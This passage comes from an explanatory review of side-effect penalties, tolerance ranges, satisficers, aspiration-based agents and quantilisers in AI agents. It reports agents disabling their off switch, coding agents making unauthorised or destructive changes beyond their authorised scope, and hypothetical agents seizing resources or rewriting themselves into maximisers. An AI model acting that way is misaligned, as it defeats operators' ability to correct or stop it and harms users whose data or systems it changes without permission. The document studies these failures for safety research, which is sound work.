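The stepwise inaction baseline fixes this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent may be penalised for rescuing the vase, but not for leaving it where it is afterwards. The method also predicts what would happen after each option if the agent then did nothing, to catch delayed effects such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. With this baseline, all three measures avoided both interference and offsetting, though unreachability still failed with the box.

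Moving baselines need a model of what would happen without the agent, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent at the wheel would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that such an agent might even let go of the wheel, because the penalty treats doing nothing as least disruptive.

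### Counting every difference or only losses

A one-sided penalty counts only losses relative to the baseline, so it resembles the landlord's minimum temperature. A two-sided penalty counts any difference, which sets a point target at whatever the agent could have reached or earned in the baseline.

The one-sided version can prevent offsetting even with the inaction baseline. The agent has more options with a rescued vase than with a broken one, and it can reverse the rescue by putting the vase back. If reachability is undiscounted, the rescue carries no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. The two-sided version penalises the extra options.

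Krakovna and colleagues also tested both versions in a world where the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal, unless it disables an off switch. These are the results with the inaction baseline:

| Penalty | Puts the vase back on the belt | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, any difference | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | No | Yes |
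| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, any difference | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes | Yes |

An agent that has been switched off can't reach or earn anything, so staying on counts as a gain. The one-sided penalty ignores gains, so it doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. The tolerance that lets a rescued vase stay intact also permits a change that the agent's operators would object to.

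Turner and colleagues separated the two problems. Their penalty, called attainable utility preservation, is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could earn from the i-th auxiliary reward function after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. If there are two auxiliary rewards, worth 10 and 8 after doing nothing and 7 and 9 after the action, the penalty is (3 + 1)/18, or 0.22. Counting only losses gives 3/18, or 0.17. The auxiliary rewards were random and told the agent nothing about what people value, yet five of them were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

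Turner and colleagues tested the full method, which is two-sided and uses a stepwise baseline, in five small worlds, and it passed every test. A one-sided version, which ignored gains, failed only the off-switch test, and a two-sided version with an inaction baseline failed only the vase test. The inaction baseline therefore caused the offsetting, and ignoring gains led the agent to disable the switch.

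For agents like these, a stepwise baseline with a two-sided penalty has worked better. But Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making improvements that people want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise baseline but counts only negative changes, because it aims to discourage only harmful effects.

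These early results come from tiny worlds, and some depend on the implementation. With the starting-state baseline, for example, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. Exact relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a small grid.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test in which the world keeps changing. Wainwright and Eckersley built it on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. Green patterns have no effect on its reward and are easy to destroy by accident. Some levels also contain "spawners", which produce yellow patterns at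 random.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent and its goals. These are the results for removing red patterns, as fractions of the maximum possible:

| Penalty weight | Task done, no spawners | Green damage, no spawners | Task done, with spawners | Green damage, with spawners | Yellow disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
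| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, a moderate penalty reduced the damage and only slightly lowered the agent's task reward. With spawners, the agent destroyed newly grown yellow patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state, similar to how Holling's ecosystem managers suppressed natural variation. At a penalty weight of 0.5, it also took 988 steps per level instead of 131. At 1.5, it did almost nothing, so yellow disruption fell to about 0.1, the measure's value even when nobody interferes.

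SafeLife's measure of damage is more tolerant than the training penalty. It simulates the world for another 1,000 steps with and without the agent's actions, then compares how often each kind of cell appears in each place. A random yellow patch that grows back differently after a disturbance therefore adds little to the score, while a missing green pattern adds a lot.

Attainable utility preservation worked better in changing worlds than a penalty for departing from the starting state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife with one auxiliary reward, the output of a network that had learned to compress images of the grid into a single number. In levels with spawners, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty wandered about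 and usually earned nothing.

In the three tasks without spawners, the starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in two, but earned less task reward in all three. A fixed baseline can therefore be a reasonable choice if the agent is the only thing changing the world. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training, so the results are weaker evidence about new levels. When the penalty weight was too high, their agent also stopped moving.

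### Language models that edit code and send email

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by testing finished models. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to these agents, replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from several automated overseers.

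For a coding agent, an obvious baseline is the code before the task, and an obvious measure of deviation is the number of changed lines. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, show why line count is a poor measure of harm. In 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models, they reverted each changed block in turn and reran the task's tests to find out which changes were necessary. On a standard set of Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the edits that the task didn't strictly need were in test files and 13% were documentation, and a reviewer may welcome both.

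Only 11% of the blocks of program code in the agents' changes were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own changes. When Goel and colleagues added behavioural checks to decide what was needed, the agents did worse than the developers by 4.5 percentage points. Of the unneeded blocks they checked, 89% changed how the program behaves. A penalty on changed lines would fall mainly on the tests and documentation, and would barely penalise a short edit that alters the program's behaviour.

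*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a list of permitted changes instead of penalising every change from a baseline. Only changes outside the list count as side effects, so it works like a tolerance range for actions. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, the reply is permitted, but an extra comment on the linked internal ticket is a side effect. If the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there are two, no change is permitted until the agent has asked which one.

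Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted 201 tasks of this kind. These models are no longer the newest. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst. Ambiguous requests caused much of this, and the rate was 4.1% among successful runs on clear requests. Instructing three of the models to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71%, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

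Someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Three independent annotators reviewed a sample of changes. In the 78 cases where most annotators reached a clear verdict, it matched the benchmark's 72 times. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation would halve the overall rate, to 7.6%.

An agent may also behave differently when its limits aren't stated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested this with harmless requests that an agent could complete within the user's authorisation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing an explicit statement of the authorised scope raised the rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent therefore stayed within a clearly stated range much more reliably than within one it had to infer from the task.

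Serious overreach seems uncommon in ordinary coding work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with three recent models in three scenarios designed to tempt them to overstep. The models' average scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is least concerning. Scores varied more by scenario than by model.

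Developers report progress on the rarer, more damaging cases. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions, such as those that cause data loss. In one OpenAI test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic said in June that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

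## Does a capable optimiser stop once it is inside the range?

In the building with a range of 16 to 24 °C, the optimiser left 954 rooms alone because their temperatures were known and every change carried a penalty. In practice, there is always some uncertainty about whether an optimiser has met its objective. If it can keep raising the probability that it has, without a penalty, a tolerance range may not make it stop.

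### The certainty argument

In *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a sensible AI would keep working even after reaching a limited target. In his best-known example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach into paperclips. John Danaher's summary for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, describes a version with a limited target of 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom argues that even with such a limit, the AI would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, because its cameras may be faulty or its memories false. It therefore does better by counting again, or by building more computers to look for mistakes, than by stopping.

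Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if the number of paperclips is in the range and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward then equals the probability that the number is in the range. The agent gains 0.009 by raising this probability from 0.99 to 0.999, and another 0.0009 by raising it to 0.9999. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so if the objective has no penalty for acting, it gives the agent no reason to stop.

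A recount produces these gains only if the agent can fix the problems it finds. Counting alone doesn't change the agent's estimate on average, because a small chance of a large fall balances a large chance of a small rise. To get from 0.99 to 0.999, the agent has to find and fix nine in ten of the cases in which it would otherwise have failed.

A wide range removes most of the doubt that comes from miscounting. Suppose the agent's count has a standard error of 1,000 paperclips. If the target is exactly 1,000,000, the agent's chance of having hit it is about 1 in 2,500, so it can gain a lot by recounting. With Danaher's range, it can make 1.15 million, which is 350 standard errors from either edge, so ordinary counting errors no longer matter. Widening the range doesn't remove doubts about faulty cameras and false memories. The certainty argument therefore applies to both kinds of target,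 but it is much stronger against an exact number than against a wide range.

The same reasoning can lead an optimiser to remove harmless variation. Suppose random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 °C shift each room after the optimiser has set its temperature. A room set to 20 °C has a 99.99% chance of ending between 16 and 24 °C, compared with 99.9% at 21 °C, 97.7% at 22 °C and 84.1% at 23 °C. If changing a setting carries no penalty, an optimiser that maximises this chance will set all 1,000 rooms to exactly 20 °C. The reward is flat across the range, but its expected value has a single peak, so the optimiser acts as if it had a point target.

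### Costs, deadlines and accepted probabilities

Bostrom allows for exceptions. In *Superintelligence*, he exempts agents with a special kind of motivation system and goals that penalise excessively wide-ranging effects. The simplest addition is a charge for acting. Suppose each round of checking and repair removes 90% of the remaining chance of failure:

| Probability of success | Gain | Worth a charge of 0.001? | Worth a charge of 0.00001? |
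|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 0.0009 | No | Yes |
| 0.9999 to 0.99999 | 0.00009 | No | Yes |
| 0.99999 to 0.999999 | 0.000009 | No | No |

The agent stops after one round at the higher charge and after three at the lower one, much as the machinist ignores errors that cost less than an adjustment. This reply works only if the charge covers what other people lose. If it covers the agent's electricity but not the land it builds on, the charge gives the agent no reason to use less land. A more capable agent may also find ways to check that take less effort, so a charge for effort restrains it less. A charge for effects would restrain a capable agent better, but designers would then have to measure side effects, which brings in the difficulties of choosing a baseline.

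Drastic action can also put the goal at risk. Suppose an agent has a 0.999 probability of meeting its goal and could raise that to 0.9999 by seizing a power station, but would fail completely if people fought back and won. Seizing the station improves its odds only if the chance of losing is below about 0.09%. This strongly restrains an agent that people can defeat, but does little to restrain the more capable agents that Bostrom has in mind.

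A time limit can make further checking worthless. If the paperclips have to exist by 5 pm, no repair after 5 pm can change the result. Grace (2014) suggests in *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. But a deadline doesn't limit what a fast agent does before it, and afterwards every action scores the same. "As soon as possible" doesn't set such a deadline, because the agent can deliver the paperclips and then go on checking. Many useful tasks also have no end. A heating system that must keep rooms in range every day has a reason to guard against next winter's power cuts, and against anyone who might switch it off.

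Designers could instead accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Raising the probability from 95% to 99.9% then gains the agent nothing. The rule assumes that the agent's estimates are sound. Bostrom objects, as Danaher reports for the IEET, that the agent might not reach 95% in a way that people would find natural. Making the paperclips and counting them once might give a probability of 96%, while covering a country with factories might give 99.99%. Both plans meet the threshold, and the objective doesn't favour the modest one.

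### Indifference is not restraint

*Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a short 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that its author called half-baked, argues that this kind of indifference is desirable. It contends that an AI with a utility function pursues a single best state of the world at the expense of everything else. If the AI were indifferent between many states, the post argues, some of them might be acceptable to people, and the AI would have no incentive to trick its creators.

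One commenter replied with an extreme case, an AI whose utility is 3 whatever happens. This AI has no incentive either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them, so its behaviour depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule. A broad set of acceptable outcomes may contain good ones, but the AI still needs some way to choose from the whole set. The commenter added that an AI with a single optimum could turn out well if that optimum happened to be good.

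The proposal is more convincing as a way to make optimisers accept human correction. Another commenter suggested that an AI with less precise goals would resist less when people steer it away from its optimum. If an occupant changes a room from 18 to 21 °C, an optimiser with a range of 16 to 24 °C has no reason to interfere, whereas one with a target of 18 °C would change it back. Uncertainty weakens this advantage near the edges of the range, because an optimiser that maximises its chance of staying in range would resist a change from 20 to 23 °C, which is closer to the upper limit.

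The model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) allows outcomes to tie, so it covers objectives with tolerance ranges, although the paper doesn't discuss them. The paper also helps to explain the AI with a constant utility, because it compares two forms of ignorance. A robot that moves according to an untrained network probably falls over, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A constant utility could lead to either result. If the tie-breaking rule picks movements at random, the robot falls over. If the rule ranks outcomes in an arbitrary order and picks the highest one the robot can achieve, the robot steers the world towards an arbitrary state. The paper's model breaks ties by outcome, as in the second case.

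Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can pursue it safely. The minimum is

D / p

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one specific outcome if it tried. D measures, in bits, how far the required level of safety is above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If the required value is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits. A typed request for 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips contains a few hundred.

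The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so knowing that a room is comfortable at 20 °C doesn't help predict whether it is comfortable at 20.1 °C. People who set tolerance ranges assume the opposite, so the theorem probably overstates how much they need to specify. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value and gives a bound of the same form, where p is now the chance of reaching a whole group of outcomes. Both versions apply to a fixed objective, and Marklund and colleagues expect designers to do better by updating the objective as they watch the agent.

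A large set of good outcomes makes one kind of disaster harder to cause by mistake. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a finite world in which an agent's scores for some states differ from people's. In the paper, the agent's scores are catastrophic if pursuing them with enough power always leads to the worst results, whatever the method of optimisation. If there are 1,000 states and people consider none of them perfect, one wrong score is enough, because the agent may give the worst state the highest score. If people consider 200 of the states perfect and value the others at two or more different levels, a catastrophe needs at least 201 wrong scores, because the agent has to mark down all 200 perfect states as well as promote the worst one.

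This rules out only guaranteed disasters. If a single score is wrong, the agent may be indifferent between 200 perfect states and one terrible state, so the tie-breaking rule matters again. An agent that breaks ties at random would pick the terrible state about 0.5% of the time.

The protection also requires the agent to agree exactly with people about some of the perfect states. In a second model, with continuous states, Cross and colleagues ignore disagreements smaller than a set tolerance. They prove that catastrophic scores can then pass any such test, however strict. For instance, the agent could score every perfect state very slightly too low and give the top score to a tiny region around the worst state. Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce such scores.

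### Satisficers that become maximisers

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. Such an agent can be indifferent to its own design as long as it reaches that level. A maximiser with the same utility function always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as the satisficer. If the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach the required level, and its standard does not rule this out.

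A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer that judges each offer separately can meet its standard only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A game show contestant requires an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. She tosses a coin and gets eight paperclips if she loses. If she wins, she is offered nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would take the ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her standard. She could also meet it by choosing a whole plan before the toss, but she would then be acting like a maximiser.

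Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by changing. The reply was that such an agent is indifferent and needs a tie-breaking rule. So Armstrong's argument is better read as showing that a satisficer may have no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, not that it wants to become one. Simon's chooser, which takes the first passing option it examines, would rewrite itself as a maximiser only if it examined that option before any other that passed. Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold in future doesn't solve the problem. One participant pointed out that the agent could blind itself or turn itself off once it was above the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

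Much of the disagreement came from different definitions of a satisficer. An agent that requires an expected number of at least nine paperclips will accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, because the expected number is ten. An agent that maximises the expected value of min(paperclips, 9) rejects that gamble and makes nine. It gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, but it is still a maximiser, and the certainty argument applies to it.

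One commenter proposed a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this utility would refuse to become an unlimited paperclip maximiser, the change that Armstrong described, because the expected number would then exceed 11. A minimum alone does not prevent that change. Armstrong replied that this agent is simply a maximiser with a bounded utility. It might also build a separate machine to make the paperclips. The upper limit gives it a reason to stop the machine in time, but no reason to restrict the machine's effects on anything other than paperclips.

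### What the objective leaves out

An agent's optimisation can push variables outside its objective to an extreme. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder to measure.

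Suppose no amount can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. If it moves resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20 when all four amounts are 5, then falls to 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof assumes that more of any rewarded attribute always increases the reward, and that all the attributes compete for the same limited resources. A second theorem gives conditions under which the total value is certain to fall below any chosen level. They require that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low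 enough.

A tolerance range breaks the condition that more is always better. If the reward stops rising once revenue and engagement reach 5 each, the system gains no reward by increasing them further, and diversity and well-being, which the reward omits, can stay at 5. If the reward stops rising only at 7 each, the other two can be at most 1 each, and the total across all four is back to 16. A cap therefore protects omitted attributes only if it leaves enough resources for them.

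Designers can also keep the original reward and set minimums for the attributes it leaves out:

| Minimums | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity at least 4 | 6.48 | 4 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 4 | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |

Each protected attribute falls to its minimum and stops there, as the room temperatures did when energy use was penalised. Setting two rough minimums brings the total close to 20, the best possible value. But the designers must know which attributes to protect and be able to measure them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure.

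The paper also considers holding every omitted attribute exactly at its starting value, which is a point target. If the reward is suitable, any increase in it is then a real gain. But in the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so holding them at 7 rules out any improvement.

Even an objective that lists every attribute can go wrong if it weights them badly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but not in the proportions people want. Its best plan may be to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Requiring a minimum level of satisfaction would prevent this, even if the designers never found the right weights.

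## How can an agent be built to aim for a range without maximising?

An agent that maximises its chance of ending inside a range has a reason to keep working, because it can nearly always raise that chance a little. Some researchers have therefore changed how the agent chooses its actions as well as its goal. An aspiration-based agent only needs to find a plan whose expected result falls in a given range. A quantiliser picks at random from the better actions among those people would normally take. A homeostatic agent tries to keep several quantities at healthy levels, and loses reward when any of them is too high or too low.

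### Passing an aspiration from step to step

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give their agent one or more metrics, such as apples bought or money spent. Each metric's total is the sum of its changes over the whole task, and the design does not assume that a higher total is better. The aspiration is the set of expected totals that the user will accept. This set is a range if there is only one metric, but with several it can be any convex shape with flat sides, such as the one given by "ten apples or oranges in all, for at most €1 each".

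The agent first works out which expected totals it can achieve. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the highest and lowest expected totals available from each state and after each action. It can also achieve any expected total in between by choosing at random between the plans that give the highest and the lowest.

Suppose action A can yield expected totals of 0 to 4, action B can yield 6 to 10, and the aspiration is 4.5 to 5.5. Neither action can reach the aspiration alone. For each action, the agent shifts a copy of the aspiration by the shortest distance that fits it inside the action's range, which gives 3 to 4 for A and 6 to 7 for B. It then picks A or B with equal probability. The lower ends of the two copies average 4.5 and the upper ends average 5.5, so the overall expected total stays within the aspiration as long as later steps keep each action's expected total within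 its copy.

The agent can also shrink the copies. If they shrink to single points, A aims for 4 and B for 6, and equal chances of A and B give an expected total of 5. Smaller copies give the agent more freedom in setting the probability of A now, but less freedom later. With points, any probability of A between 25 and 75% keeps the expected total between 4.5 and 5.5, whereas full-width copies require exactly 50%.

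After the action, chance decides which state comes next, and the aspiration has to follow. Say the agent picks B and aims for 6 to 7. With equal probability it has good luck, after which totals of 7 to 13 are possible, or bad luck, after which only 5 to 7 are. The middle of its aspiration, 6.5, lies an eighth of the way up B's range of 6 to 10, so the agent finds the point an eighth of the way up each new range and centres a copy there:

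| | Totals still possible | New centre | New aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good luck | 7 to 13 | 7.75 | 7.25 to 8.25 |
| Bad luck | 5 to 7 | 5.25 | 5 to 5.5 |

After bad luck, a full-width copy would extend below 5, so the agent shrinks it to half its width. The two new aspirations average 6.125 to 6.875, which is inside 6 to 7. Because every step keeps the average inside the previous aspiration, the expected total is certain to end up in the original aspiration if the agent's model is correct and that aspiration overlaps what is achievable. The proof covers tasks that have finitely many states and never return the agent to an earlier one.

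The calculation is fairly fast. For d metrics, the agent replaces the full set of achievable totals with a simpler shape that has d + 1 corners (a triangle for two metrics). Each corner is the result of one reference plan. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. The time for each decision is proportional to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference plans, but in simulations with one to eight metrics the average number of attempts stayed below 2d + 1.

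A range can turn into a point target during the task. One schedule in the paper shrinks the aspiration evenly, so that it reaches a single point by the final step. This spreads the agent's freedom over the whole task but leaves very little for the last few steps.

### An average in range, with no outcome in range

In the first example, the overall expected total is 5, but the agent always ends up following a plan with an expected total of about 4 or about 6, both outside the range of 4.5 to 5.5. If the metric were the Earth's average temperature, an agent could meet an aspiration for a pre-industrial climate by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

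The method of passing on aspirations can leave actual totals further from the target. Suppose an agent aims for an expected total of 10 apples. Its first step yields 14 or 2 with equal probability. After 14 it can change nothing, and after 2 it can pick up to 8 more. To keep the expected total at 10, the agent must stop at 6 whenever it starts with 2. An agent that instead picked the missing 8 would end with 14 or 10. Its expected total would be 12, which breaks the aspiration, but its average squared error would be 8 instead of 16.

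Designers can reduce the problem by making the agent prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low. The design already allows a stricter remedy, in which they set an aspiration for the probability of ending in range, such as 0.95 to 1. If A always ended at 4 or below and B at 6 or above, the agent would find in advance that it could not meet this aspiration.

### What to do with the remaining freedom

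Many plans usually meet an aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. At each step it picks one candidate action freely from the whole list, then picks others that can compensate for it. It makes the first candidate as likely to be chosen as the aspiration allows. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for picking candidates, including similarity to a default policy learned from people.

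Another criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future. If the agent's last action can lead to any of n final states, each with certainty, the disordering potential is the natural logarithm of n, or 2.08 for eight final states and 0.69 for two. The criterion favours states from which a malfunctioning agent could do less.

The paper advises against minimising any of these scores, since that would bring back the optimisation that the design is meant to avoid. Instead, the agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to

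exp(−β × loss of a)

With β = 1, an action leading to the state with two possible endings is four times as likely as one leading to the state with eight.

Criteria of this kind can have unintended effects. In an example from the same research project, an agent has seven days to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. A rule meant to keep its aspirations away from the extremes made it pick 6, 6 and 2 apples on the first three days and then rest. A rule meant to avoid extreme daily amounts made it do nothing for four days and then pick 2, 6 and 6. Both rules were based only on the next step, and under each the agent picked the maximum amount on two days.

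### Learning to hit an aspiration

Before developing the planning method, which needs a model of the task, the project tried to build aspirations into Q-learning. In the first version, the agent aimed for a point a fixed fraction λ of the way from its lowest estimate of future reward to its highest, with λ = 0 for minimising and λ = 1 for maximising. This worked predictably when actions affected only the immediate reward. Otherwise, the expected total could be far from proportional to λ. In one small task it was 20λ², so λ = 0.5 gave 5 instead of 10.

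A second version set the desired total directly and rescaled it at every step. It showed promise on repeated choices between slot machines but fell short in grid worlds. Ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the best action first, whereas an agent with an aspiration needs accurate value estimates. Suppose two actions really yield 8 and 4, and the agent aims for 6. With correct estimates, it would choose each action half the time. If its estimates are 6 and 3, it always chooses the first action and gets 8. A maximiser would correctly choose the first action with either set of estimates.

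The trained agents made this mistake. Their early estimates were too low, so they began each episode by taking the maximising actions and overshot. They later learned to avoid reward towards the end of each episode. Training the upper and lower estimates separately helped. After a million steps, rescaling did as well on two of the tasks as simply subtracting each reward from the remaining aspiration, but performance on an empty grid was still poor. Dima and colleagues still describe preliminary results with a single metric as a sign that learning is viable.

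An agent without a model also can't check in advance whether its aspiration is achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple rule for choosing repeatedly between options, which values each one at

share of past trials × (average result − satisfaction level)

If an option averages 0.6 and the level is 0.55, choosing it more often raises its value, so the agent settles on it. If the level is 0.7, every option falls short, and choosing one more often makes its value more negative, so the agent keeps switching even though one option is clearly better than the rest.

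### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different safeguard, the quantiliser, which limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With 100 equally likely actions and q = 0.1, it chooses each of the top ten with a probability of 10%.

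A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so if harm is never negative, expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose people take a disastrous action once in a million times and it does 1,000 units of damage, for an expected harm of 0.001. With q = 0.1, a quantiliser's expected harm from that action is at most 0.01. If a flaw in the objective gives the action the top score, a maximiser takes it every time and does 1,000 units of damage.

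A smaller q improves the measured score but weakens the bound. Suppose scores in the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the expected harm that the score leaves out is 1:

| q | Average measured score | Highest possible expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

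The best guarantee, about 86, comes at q = 0.14. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm can achieve higher expected utility.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when such a guarantee is available. The hidden part of an action's value, which the objective omits, must have an upper limit. Otherwise large hidden benefits in some demonstrations could cancel out large hidden harms in others, and a quantiliser might select the harmful ones. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit doesn't, either maximising or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

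Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and a maximising agent learned to lean and fall over. The quantilisers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest rewards, and they beat the maximisers on true performance in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did substantially better only on the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore came from staying close to human behaviour rather than from selecting the demonstrations with the highest rewards.

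The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilises each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Ranking whole plans instead keeps the factor at 10, but the number of plans grows very quickly with their length. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilisers handle badly, and notes that everything depends on the trusted distribution. For example, a quantiliser can avoid handing its task to a maximiser only if that distribution makes doing so very unlikely. How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. Carey's method needed hundreds or thousands of demonstrations of each small task.

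### Several needs at once

Animals need enough food, water and warmth, and too much of any of them is harmful. A homeostatic objective applies this pattern to a machine. Pihlakas and Pyykkö have proposed such objectives as safer because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions, as Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, notes. The simplest formula is

reward = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the level of quantity i, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its weight. Advocates usually speak of keeping each quantity within a good-enough range, but this formula sets a point target for each one. A version with real ranges replaces each squared error with the squared distance from a range, as in the heating example.

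Suppose a household agent should keep 8 to 12 apples and 8 to 12 loaves in stock, with equal weights. If its reward were the number of items, 20 apples and no loaves would score the same as ten of each. Under the range formula, ten of each has a loss of 0, while 20 apples and no loaves has a loss of 64 + 64 = 128, so extra apples can't make up for missing loaves. Squaring also gives the agent more reason to restock the item with the largest shortfall, since reducing a shortfall from 4 to 3 cuts the loss by 7, while reducing one from 1 to 0 cuts it by only 1.

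The weights can still let an agent neglect something. With a weight of 100 on apples and 1 on loaves, being one apple short loses 100 and having no loaves loses 64. If the agent can't avoid both, it lets the bread run out. Some aims, such as saving money, have no natural upper limit, so designers can give them diminishing returns instead of a range.

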